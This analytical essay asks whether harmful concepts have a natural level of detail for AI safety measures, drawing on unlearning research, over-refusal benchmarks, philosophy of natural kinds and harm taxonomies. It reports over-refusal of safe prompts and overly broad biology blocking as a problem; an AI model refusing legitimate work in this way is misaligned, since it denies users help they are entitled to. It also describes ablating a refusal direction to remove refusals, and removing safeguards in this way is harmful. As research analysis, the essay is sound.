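# Is there a natural granularity for the harmful concepts that AI safety measures target?

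## What safety measures target and what granularity means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with harmful projects as well as harmless ones. To try to prevent harmful uses, developers write usage policies, train models to refuse certain requests, try to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, and look inside the network for signs of harmful content. Each measure needs a target, which is a description of the harm it should catch, and someone has to decide how detailed that description should be. A target could be as broad as "biology" or as narrow as "making an influenza strain spread more easily".

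Granularity is how finely someone divides a domain into concepts. A coarse division has few broad concepts and a fine one has many narrow ones. The open question is whether harmful concepts have a stable level of detail that developers could discover and design safety measures around, or whether the level is a choice.

### One aim, four targets

Suppose a developer wants its model to give no help with biological weapons.

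A content policy targets categories, which can vary widely in breadth. In the weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for people who use Claude, one item covers developing "dangerous materials" of any sort, while another covers modifying biological agents to change their lethality, transmissibility or resistance to medical countermeasures. A developer can also keep the topic broad and narrow the target by restricting only certain kinds of response. Under *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, a response may describe the creation of indiscriminate weapons but may not enable or encourage it.

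Refusal training targets a class of requests. The developer further trains the model on example requests, some paired with refusals and others with helpful replies. The class could be as narrow as requests for production steps or as broad as any question about a dangerous pathogen, including a nurse's question about anthrax vaccination. The model learns the boundary only from examples on either side of it, so the class it refuses may differ from the one the developer intended.

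Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge. The target is a forget set, the examples that define the knowledge to remove, and a retain set defines what to keep. A narrow forget set might contain papers on enhancing pathogens, while a broad one might cover most of virology.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a network computes its outputs, look for targets inside the model, such as a pattern of internal activity that accompanies requests about biological weapons. That pattern could represent harm in general, weapons, or one laboratory technique.

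### How unlearning works

The best-known work on this target is *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. They divided biology knowledge into three levels: general biology, expert virology, and weapons recipes. The questions test the middle level because publishing recipes would be dangerous, and removing the expertise just below them should also remove much of the danger.

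Their unlearning method, CUT, works on the numbers that the network computes at one of its layers. It starts from a keyword such as "bioterrorism" and takes the difference between the model's internal state on "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and on "You are an expert at bioterrorism". Call that difference $v$. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,v)\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2,$$

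where $M_0$ is the internal state of the original model, $M$ that of the model under training, $x_f$ a text from the forget set and $x_r$ a text from the retain set. The constant $c$ sets how hard to push and $\alpha$ how much weight retention gets. The left-hand term pushes the model towards a novice's state on hazardous text. The right-hand term holds it still on everything else. (A successor method, RMU, which turns up often in later papers, pushes towards a random direction instead.)

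On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT preserved college biology but not introductory virology. Li and colleagues attribute this to their retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and did not mark ordinary virology as worth keeping.

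So the retain set defines the target as much as the forget set does. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point generally and supports it with an experiment on the 1986 Challenger disaster. With an older set of training questions, a standard unlearning method called GradDiff reduced the model's accuracy on facts it should have kept from 51.1% to 23.8%. With training questions that marked the target's boundary more finely, the same method left accuracy at 45.2%.

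Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want "unlearning" to mean only the deletion of listed training data, with success defined as a model (nearly) indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. By that standard, the biology work above is capability suppression. The distinction is useful here whatever the terminology, because once someone has listed the documents to delete, no level of detail remains to choose. With "forget how to make a bomb", as they point out, somebody still has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. Safety papers mostly use "unlearning" in this looser sense, and it is unsettled whether the knowledge is actually removed. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning knowledge with both good and bad uses, cites evidence that current methods may only hide it.

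### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in which each activation has 4,096 numbers. You can picture such an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

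A direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Maskey and colleagues took the mean activation over harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the mean over harmless requests that it answered:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}.$$

The choice of the two groups of requests determines the granularity. Using harmful requests of every sort as one group gives a direction for harm or refusal in general, while comparing weapons requests with ordinary virology requests would give a much narrower direction.

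Steering means changing activations while the model runs, by adding a multiple of a direction or taking it away. To remove a direction altogether (ablation), one rescales $r$ to length one, writes it $\hat r$, and replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - (h\cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

When Maskey and colleagues did this, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. This is evidence that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

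A linear probe gives weaker evidence. It is a classifier that predicts a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. High accuracy shows that the activations carry enough information to predict the label, but not that the model uses that information, or even that the probe has found the intended concept. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to tell correct refusals from mistaken ones and got almost perfect accuracy from the first layer onwards. They suspected that the probe was relying on differences in the prompts' wording, since the two groups came from different datasets.

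Probes and averaged directions both require a researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0.$$

Each entry $d_i$ is a direction, $z_i$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Researchers call the entries features, or latents, and label each one after training by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to text about pathogens and another to text about fraud.

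The granularity of the features found by dictionary learning depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, and not only on the model. A larger dictionary may replace a broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting) or leave the broad feature inactive on cases where a narrower one activates instead (feature absorption).

### Coverage and over-blocking

Two numbers describe what a target does in practice. Coverage is the share of truly harmful cases that a measure catches. Over-blocking is the share of legitimate cases that it wrongly blocks, refuses or degrades:

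$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{harmful cases caught}}{\text{all harmful cases}}, \qquad \text{over-blocking} = \frac{\text{legitimate cases blocked}}{\text{all legitimate cases}}.$$

Take 10,100 biology requests, 100 of them harmful. The counts below are invented, but they show the usual shape of the problem.

| Target | Harmful, caught (of 100) | Legitimate, blocked (of 10,000) | Coverage | Over-blocking |
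|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question about dangerous pathogens | 95 | 1,500 | 95% | 15% |
| Help making a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread | 60 | 50 | 60% | 0.5% |

Harmful requests are rare, so even a modest rate of over-blocking stops far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Only about one in seventeen requests blocked under the broad target is harmful. The narrow target raises that share to slightly more than half, but it lets through 35 more harmful requests.

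To use either formula, someone must be able to say which cases are truly harmful. That judgment needs a standard, and the standard has a granularity too. A rater who counts any discussion of anthrax production as harmful will report different coverage from one who follows the MLCommons rule, which allows descriptions.

Researchers measure over-blocking mostly with hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones in topic and wording. Many papers call the refusal of such safe prompts over-refusal. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, including a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts with small edits, such as asking how to kill a person. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and collected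 80,000 of these, plus 600 harmful prompts as a check. OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, selected because several leading models had refused them. Scores on that subset are good for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are wrongly refused.

Coverage and over-blocking tend to rise together. Across 32 models, most of them now old, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a smaller comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of safe prompts and 81.3% of unsafe ones, Llama 3.3 refused 5.4% and 83.75%, and Qwen2-VL refused the largest share of both.

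These results compare models that differ in training and in how readily they refuse, so they don't show the effect of granularity. A developer can make a model refuse more or less readily without redrawing the target. Redrawing the target might work better than adjusting how readily the model refuses. If a developer splits "questions about dangerous pathogens" into vaccine work, disease surveillance, enhancement and so on, it can block enhancement and allow the rest. Redrawing might also work worse, because a harmful request that fits none of the listed concepts gets through, and finer distinctions are harder for a classifier to apply. A measure built from narrow concepts can still be broad overall, since a developer that blocks fifty of them may block as much as one that blocks "biology".

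### Parents, siblings and descendants

Researchers arrange concepts in a hierarchy to compare levels of detail. A broader concept is the parent of the narrower ones directly beneath it, which are siblings of each other. A concept's descendants are all the concepts below it, at any depth. In the MLCommons benchmark, "indiscriminate weapons" is the parent of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. Anthropic's item on modifying biological agents would fit one level further down, under biological weapons.

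A measure's generalization is how far its effect on one concept extends to the narrower concepts beneath it. Its specificity is how far it leaves the parent and sibling concepts unaffected. In their Challenger test, Peleg and colleagues trained a model to forget the Challenger disaster, then asked it about the shuttle's earlier flights (the parent concept), the Columbia disaster (a sibling), and increasingly distant topics, in sixteen tiers. They also asked for the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench that shares only a name with the shuttle.

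Unlike the Challenger disaster, harmful concepts usually belong to two hierarchies at once, one based on purpose and the other on subject matter. Enhancing a virus for an attack belongs under weapons with nerve gas, but also under virology with vaccine design and gene therapy. Policies usually classify by purpose, but a forget set made of scientific papers follows subject matter, so its side effects fall on neighbouring topics in that hierarchy, which are mostly legitimate. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their questions. They included the engineering of viral vectors, which they knew to be valuable for gene therapy, because they judged that wide access to it could do harm.

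### What depends on the answer

Anthropic has already changed the level at which its safeguards target biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, accepting that many of these blocks would be false positives. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut those blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

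If harmful concepts have a natural granularity, for instance one that independent taxonomies and independently trained models keep arriving at, then "almost all biology" can be the wrong level and "virology" the right one, regardless of how much anyone minds a blocked request. Developers could check a target against that level before launch, and could hope that a boundary that works for a policy would also work for a forget set or a feature. If there is no such level, a boundary can only be better or worse for some purpose, and the developer has to defend it by comparing the harm it stops with the legitimate work it blocks. A company with different users, or a less capable model, could then draw the line elsewhere and be equally right. Anthropic defended the broad launch by its consequences, arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

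## What would make a level of detail natural

Three tests could support the claim that a level of detail, such as virology within biology, is natural:

- Convergence: independent people, models or methods draw the same boundaries.
- Uniqueness: one level fits the structure of the data better than the levels above and below it.
- Usefulness: errors are lowest at one level, whatever technique the developer uses and however it weighs a missed harm against a wrong block.

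A level of detail can pass one test of naturalness and fail another. Most countries set the start of adulthood at 18, for example, but people don't change much on that birthday. These countries chose the same age because a law needs a specific age and legislators copy each other.

### Natural kinds

Convergence on the same categories would mean more if those categories existed whether or not anyone used them. Philosophers call such categories natural kinds, and gold is the usual example. Every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does, so chemists who had never met would end up with the same category.

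Few kinds are as clearly defined as gold. Tigers, for example, have no single trait that is both common to all of them and unique to them. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a kind can instead be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers share stripes, anatomy and diet because they share ancestors and interbreed. A white tiger lacks the typical orange coat but is still a tiger.

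Phishing could be a kind in this sense. A false sender, an urgent tone and a link to a fake login page occur together because the fraud needs all of them to work. This also suggests that we can find the right level by looking for where the mechanism operates. "Crime" is too broad to have one mechanism. "Phishing emails that imitate banks" is probably too narrow, since emails that imitate delivery companies work the same way.

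Showing that a harmful concept is a natural kind would prove less if the standard is easy to meet. Boyd (1991) observed that realist philosophers had come to treat almost all kinds, except the most clearly arbitrary, as natural in at least some respects. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus (2014) argues that being a property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, and that clusters are better understood as what some natural kinds consist of. So a developer who showed that phishing is a property cluster would not yet have shown that it is a natural kind.

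John Dupré's *The Disorder of Things* defends promiscuous realism, which gives less support to the idea of one right level. On this view, people can sort the same things in many ways that all track real differences, and the best way depends on their purpose. A cook can group onions with garlic and separate both from lilies without being wrong about botany. "Virology" and "weapons" could then both be real categories, and no further fact would make either the correct target.

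Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, notes that Dupré's main arguments all come from debates about biological species, so it isn't obvious that they apply elsewhere. But Dupré's promiscuous realism may fit categories of harm better than it fits species. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* illustrates the view with psychiatric categories, which overlap and serve several professions, as categories of harm do.

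If Dupré is right, people with the same purpose should still converge on the same categories, because they want the same things from them. Agreement among the policy teams of five AI companies would therefore fit either view. Agreement among a policy team, an insurer's fraud department and a model trained without harm labels would be much better evidence for a natural kind.

### Whether "harmful" can be a natural kind

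An obvious objection is that "harmful" expresses a judgement, and the things it covers have no mechanism in common. Nerve gas, a forged invoice and a racist joke are grouped together only because people object to the results. Even the same request can be harmful or harmless depending on who sends it and why.

The philosopher Ian Hacking would probably have shared the doubt. His paper *On Boyd* (1991) praised the cluster theory as the best recent work on natural kinds, but added, "I resist the incursion of natural kinds into human kinds." Elsewhere, he argued that people respond to being classified, so a classification changes the people it describes. Harmful requests, unlike gold atoms, change in a similar way. If a developer blocks one way of asking for a phishing email, fraudsters ask in another way.

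One possible reply is that evaluative terms can name natural kinds. Boyd first presented the cluster theory in 1988 as part of a defence of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. He argued that goodness is itself a cluster of things that meet human needs and support one another. If that is right, harm might be a cluster too. But a content policy based on this reply would have to assume both moral realism and Boyd's account of goodness, which is a lot to assume.

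A more modest reply, which doesn't require moral realism, seems to me a better fit for how safety measures work. "Disease" is also partly evaluative, since it covers conditions that are bad to have. Yet coronary heart disease and multiple sclerosis are different conditions, and doctors discovered the difference. Similarly, "harmful" could group activities for evaluative reasons while each activity has boundaries of its own. The question about natural granularity then applies to the more specific concepts that "harmful" covers. A developer needs values to decide which of them to block, but where one ends and the next begins is a matter of fact.

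Even if a concept matches a real cluster, that cluster can contain both harmful and legitimate cases. The techniques that make a virus more transmissible, for example, are much the same in a defensive laboratory as in a weapons programme, so a safety measure that targets them could also block legitimate research.

### The basic level

The best-known evidence for a natural level of detail comes from psychology. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) studied nine hierarchies of everyday things, each with three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 categories from these hierarchies, and judges then corrected the lists.

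| Hierarchy | Shared attributes, broad level | Middle level | Narrow level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |

As categories become more specific, most of the attributes their members share appear in one step. You learn almost nothing about an object from knowing that it is furniture, a lot from knowing that it is a chair, and little more from knowing that it is a kitchen chair. Rosch and colleagues called the middle level basic, meaning the most inclusive level at which the members of a category have many attributes in common.

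Other measures picked out the same level, so uniqueness and convergence both hold for objects such as chairs and hammers. When students named pictures, they used the basic name more than 98% of the time, even when only a narrower name would have told the pictures in a set apart. Three-year-olds used a basic-level name in 269 of 270 cases. American Sign Language had consistent signs for 90% of the basic categories of non-biological objects, compared with 33% of the broader categories and 8% of the narrower ones.

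The basic level still varied from person to person. Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and sparrow to be basic categories, based on earlier work in anthropology, but for their students the basic categories were tree, fish and bird. They suspected that city dwellers didn't know enough about maples. One participant, a former airplane mechanic, could list many more attributes of airplanes than the others and knew different movements for working on different types. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later took up whether the basic level lies in the world or in the mind of the perceiver.

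Rosch and colleagues thought the basic level depends on both what people know and the attributes of the things they categorize. Knowledge can move the basic level down, but in their view only until too few attributes are left to separate one category from another. That limit can shift if the whole set of things being categorized changes. For example, if the only things in the world were very short Phillips screwdrivers, small differences in length could separate basic categories.

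This matters for harm because developers do redraw the set. A team that reads only fraud reports might reasonably see ten basic kinds of fraud where someone writing a general policy sees one. Rosch and colleagues also limited their claims to concrete objects, noting that members of abstract categories such as democracy need not share shapes or movements. Most harmful requests resemble these abstract categories more than they resemble concrete objects.

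### A formula for the best level

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, tried to calculate which level should be basic. Two simple measures don't work. Cue validity, $P(c\mid f)$, is the probability that something belongs to category $c$ given that it has feature $f$. It always favours the broadest category, since a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Category validity, $P(f\mid c)$, is the probability of the feature given the category. It generally favours the narrowest category, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

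Safety measures face the same two biases. If $f$ is "harmful" and $c$ is "blocked", cue validity is coverage, the share of harmful requests that are blocked, which a developer can maximise by blocking everything. Category validity is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, which usually rises as the target shrinks to the most blatant cases. Neither measure is enough on its own to choose a level of detail.

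Corter and Gluck proposed a measure called category utility:

$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_k \left[P(f_k\mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2\right].$$

It measures how much better someone can guess an object's features after learning its category. The probabilities are squared on the assumption that a person who knows that a feature occurs with probability $p$ guesses that it is present with probability $p$, and so correctly guesses its presence with probability $p \times p$. The factor $P(c)$ reduces the score of rare categories, because they seldom help with guessing.

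In their example, tabloids make up 33% of newspapers. If 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers, that feature contributes $0.33 \times (0.81 - 0.36) \approx 0.15$. Black ink contributes nothing, because every newspaper has it.

In three of Rosch's hierarchies, all nine basic categories had higher category utility than the categories above and below them. In the fruit hierarchy, the average was 0.69 for narrow categories such as Macintosh apple, 1.13 for basic ones such as apple, and 0 for fruit. In an experiment with made-up tools, people were also fastest to verify membership at the level with the highest utility.

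The zero for fruit is weak evidence, though, because the calculation treated fruit as the whole population, so learning that something was a fruit couldn't help anyone. When Corter and Gluck added an artificial contrasting category to each hierarchy, the basic level scored highest in only five of nine cases, and "fruit" scored higher than apple, peach and grapes. They argued that the artificial contrast exaggerated how distinctive the broad categories were. When they let the contrasting category share two features with fruit, apple and peach scored highest again.

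The result also depends on Corter and Gluck's choice to compare the mean utility per category at each level. If the utilities are summed instead, the narrowest level has the highest total in all three hierarchies. For fruit, six narrow categories at 0.69 total about 4.1, while three basic ones at 1.13 total about 3.4. Splitting a category can never lower the total, because the finer division keeps all the information in the coarser one. Averaging penalizes each extra category by dividing the total by the number of categories, which is why a middle level scores best.

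Corter and Gluck found that replacing the squares with logarithms, which gives a measure based on information, produced nearly the same ranking of categories. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that people learn the categories that share the most information with the features of their experience. When categories have sharp boundaries, splitting them further can't reduce that shared information either, so something else has to limit the number of categories.

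Anyone who applied such a measure to harmful requests would therefore first have to choose the population, the list of features and the penalty for each category. They would probably also want to weight the features, because whether an answer helps someone build a weapon matters more than whether it contains a table. Category utility counts every feature equally, although Corter and Gluck note that weights would be easy to add.

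### Natural latents

A recent mathematical result comes closer to explaining why different minds might have to share a concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent, a variable $\Lambda$ that it doesn't observe directly. The agents may use quite different latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions.

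The first is mediation. Once you know the latent, one observation tells you nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The second is redundancy. Either observation is enough, on its own, to work out the latent:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error.

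Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated portions, which gives redundancy. Once you know the temperature, you can learn essentially nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the exact state of those in the other, which gives mediation.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Intuitively, anything that can be learned from each observation alone must be information that they share, and all the shared information passes through the mediating latent. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

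Conversely, an agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of whatever latent the other agent uses only if its own latent is natural. This is because the other agent might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, and either choice satisfies mediation.

The two conditions also limit granularity. Suppose the observations are two paragraphs from a paper about influenza. "Biology" is too broad because, although you could infer it from either paragraph, knowing it would still leave you something to learn from the first paragraph about the second, namely that it was likely to mention influenza. The particular measurement in the first paragraph is too narrow, because you may not be able to infer it from the second. "Influenza" might satisfy both conditions, at least roughly. In general, a natural latent contains everything that both observations reveal and nothing beyond what mediation requires.

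That is uniqueness of a strong kind, but it is relative to the observations. Replace the two paragraphs with two whole papers from a virology journal, and the shared concept might be virology. Replace them with two books from a science library, and it might be no narrower than biology. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide the world into observations, and they note that a natural latent need not exist for a given division. (Mathematicians have also proved uniqueness theorems for feature dictionaries, under conditions of their own.)

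Small errors in the two conditions weaken the theorem's conclusion only slightly. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each. Redundancy fails by about 0.058 bits, but the theorem still guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A participant in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* noted that there is no such guarantee if the agents' predictions agree only approximately. That makes the theorem harder to apply to real people and models, whose predictions never agree exactly.

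The same discussion raised a difficulty that bears directly on harm: people often care about things that ordinary observations don't come close to determining. Purpose is one of them. A nurse and an attacker could send the same question about anthrax, and nothing in the text would show which of them wrote it. Subject matter is easier to identify, since almost any paragraph of a virology paper shows that it is about virology. So if models converge on natural latents of text, I expect their shared concepts to be closer to topics than to intentions.

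### Precision as a matter of cost

Lawyers have faced a version of this problem for much longer, and an influential group of them treats it as a question of cost. Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) describes the precision of a rule, which amounts to its granularity, as how finely it distinguishes different sorts of behaviour. The first edition (Kaplow, 1997) cites Ehrlich and Posner (1974) and Diver (1983) on how precision affects legal costs and behaviour. Ehrlich and Posner treated the best degree of precision as the one that minimises the total cost of making, applying and misapplying the law.

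Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, explains the problem with an example about airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could write any of these rules:

1. Nobody may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday.
2. Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
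3. Nobody may fly one if their age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match a disqualifying combination in a long set of tables.

Diver judges rules by whether people understand the words the same way (transparency), whether they can apply them without much effort (accessibility), and whether the results match the aim (congruence). The age limit is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones fly. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the aim, but different officials will read it differently. The tables could be clear and accurate, but they are slow to use. Fixing one fault tends to bring back another. If the regulator exempts "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds, for example, somebody has to decide what that means.

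Content policies have the same options. A list of banned words resembles the age limit, "do not assist with anything harmful" resembles unreasonable risk, and a fifty-page manual for moderators resembles the tables. Diver would estimate the social costs and benefits of each and choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

Diver also suggests measuring a rule's transparency by giving people hypothetical cases and checking how often they agree. Researchers use almost exactly this method to measure agreement between the people who label harmful text. Such agreement proves little about whether a boundary is natural, because people can apply an arbitrary rule consistently. Diver's example of a perfectly transparent rule is that nobody whose surname ends in a vowel may be a pilot, which everyone would apply identically. The convergence test therefore requires people to arrive at the boundary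 separately, without shared instructions.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court decides the content of a standard afterward. Rules typically take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret each time. A popular chatbot applies its policy to an enormous number of requests, so the extra work of writing a more detailed policy is tiny per request. The main limit on detail is then likely to be how accurately a classifier or a moderator can apply the policy.

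On this view, the best level of precision depends on the rulemaker's costs and tools. Under the usefulness test, harm is an exception if the best level stays the same when those costs and tools change.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer receives 1,000 requests, of which 40 are harmful. Allowing a harmful request does 20 units of harm, and blocking a legitimate one does 1. The developer can only sort requests into categories and block or allow each category as a whole.

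With a single category, blocking everything would cost 960, so the developer allows everything and pays $40 \times 20 = 800$.

Now suppose the developer divides the requests into four categories of 250, containing 30, 8, 2 and 0 harmful requests. Blocking the first category gives a loss of 220, and allowing it would give a loss of 600, so the developer blocks it. The developer allows the other three because blocking any of them would give a larger loss. The total loss is $220 + 160 + 40 = 420$.

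The developer next splits the first category into a group of 50 requests, 28 of them harmful, and a group of 200, 2 of them harmful. It then blocks the 50 and allows the 200. The loss falls to $22 + 40 + 160 + 40 = 262$.

So far we have assumed that the developer sorts every request correctly. Suppose instead that it puts half of the harmful requests and half of the legitimate ones from the group of 50 into the neighbouring group of 200, which it allows. The developer now misses 26 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 11 legitimate ones, for a total penalty of 531.

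| Division | What the developer blocks | Coverage | Over-blocking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 800 |
| Four categories | One category of 250 | 75% | 22.9% | 420 |
| Five, after the split | The group of 50 | 70% | 2.3% | 262 |
| Five, with half the group of 50 misfiled | The 25 that remain | 35% | 1.1% | 531 |

The split stops helping once the developer misfiles about 29% of the group of 50. A developer that noticed the misfiling could also block the neighbouring group, but that would bring the loss back to 420, the same as with four categories.

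In the final case, sorting is perfect again and each miss adds a loss of 200. With four categories, the developer blocks the first three, for a total loss of 710. When the first category is split in two, the developer blocks both halves, and the total loss is still 710. The split is as real as before, but it does not change what the developer blocks.

Even if the data divide most sharply at one level of detail, that doesn't settle which level a policy should use. The group of 50 is 56% harmful and its neighbour is 1% harmful, whether the penalty for a miss is 20 or 200. Category utility wouldn't change either, because its formula doesn't include penalties. A developer could therefore be right to ignore this level even if a researcher is right that the data divide most sharply there.

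Two developers' policies can agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to whether a level of detail is natural. If one developer assigns a penalty of 20 to a miss and another assigns 200, they would block different things even if they had found identical groups, so comparing their lists of blocked topics would overstate their disagreement. Two developers with similar penalties and classifiers could also settle on the same level because of those similarities, rather than because the level is natural. To test for convergence, it is better to compare the categories each developer uses before deciding what to block.

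The usefulness test is very demanding. If sorting is perfect and extra categories add no burden, splitting a category can never make the result worse, because the developer can treat both halves alike. The finest division would then be at least as good as any other, and usually there would be no single best level short of it. Only sorting errors and the burden of extra categories can make a coarser level better, and both depend on the technique. In this example, no level is best for every classifier and every burden.

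A weaker test may be reasonable. With accurate sorting, this split lowers the total for any miss cost between about 0.8 and 99, so developers who disagree widely about how bad a miss is could still agree to make the split. A level of detail that remained useful across such a range would be worth knowing about, even if it failed the full test.

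## Do published harm taxonomies agree on their categories

Companies and researchers have published dozens of harm taxonomies, which are lists or hierarchies of harmful content for a classifier to flag or a benchmark to test. They offer a simple way to apply the convergence test. If harmful concepts have a natural level of detail, people who wrote these taxonomies separately should have chosen similar categories at a similar depth.

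Some of the lists belong to classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's classifier with six categories, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 for the fourth version. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* names the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service.

Other lists belong to benchmarks. MLCommons published a draft of its hazard list in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a year before AILuminate. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) prints the full hierarchy of CatQA, a set of harmful questions that researchers also use to study how models represent harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for SORRY-Bench and SALAD-Bench, two tests of whether models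 refuse. Two newer lists are *SafetyFlow* (2025), which AI agents generated, and *HarmProfile* (2026), which sorts the harmful material that leading models produce.

| Taxonomy | Author and date | Purpose | Levels | Categories, broadest level first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Inan and colleagues, 2023 | Classifier | 1 | 6 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | MLCommons, 2024 | Benchmark | 3 | 13, then two finer levels |
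| AILuminate v1.0 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark | 2 | 3, 12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | Classifier | 1 | 14 |
| OpenAI moderation | OpenAI, 2024 | Classifier | 2 | 6, with 7 narrower ones |
| CatQA | Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024 | Test questions | 2 | 11, 55 |
| SORRY-Bench | Xie and colleagues, 2024 | Benchmark | 2 | 4, 45 |
| SALAD-Bench | Lijun Li and colleagues, 2024 | Benchmark | 3 | 6, 16, 66 |
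| SafetyFlow | *SafetyFlow*, 2025 | Benchmark | 3 | 7, 51, 265 |
| HarmProfile | *HarmProfile*, 2026 | Evaluation of models | 2 | 15, 57 |

The lists clearly differ in depth, with between 6 and 265 categories at their finest level. But seven of the ten have between 11 and 16 categories at some level (or, for OpenAI, in total), which could be cited as evidence for a natural level.

Taxonomies may have similar numbers of categories because a dozen or so definitions is convenient. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a list simple enough for companies, academics and regulators to adopt. The number changes when fewer categories are more convenient, as when *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven so that each has enough training examples, and accepts that the merger loses information. Taxonomies with similar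 counts can also cover different harms. CatQA's 11 categories include malware and political campaigning, but AILuminate has no category for either.

### Which lists copy from which

Llama Guard 4's 14 categories are the 13 in the MLCommons taxonomy plus code interpreter abuse, meaning attempts to misuse a tool that lets the model run programs. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the previous version's list this way, and NVIDIA gives the same origin for version 4. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has 12 categories because it folds elections into specialized advice. *SalamahBench* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic, also follows the MLCommons list, and MLCommons reuses the list in a second benchmark that tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

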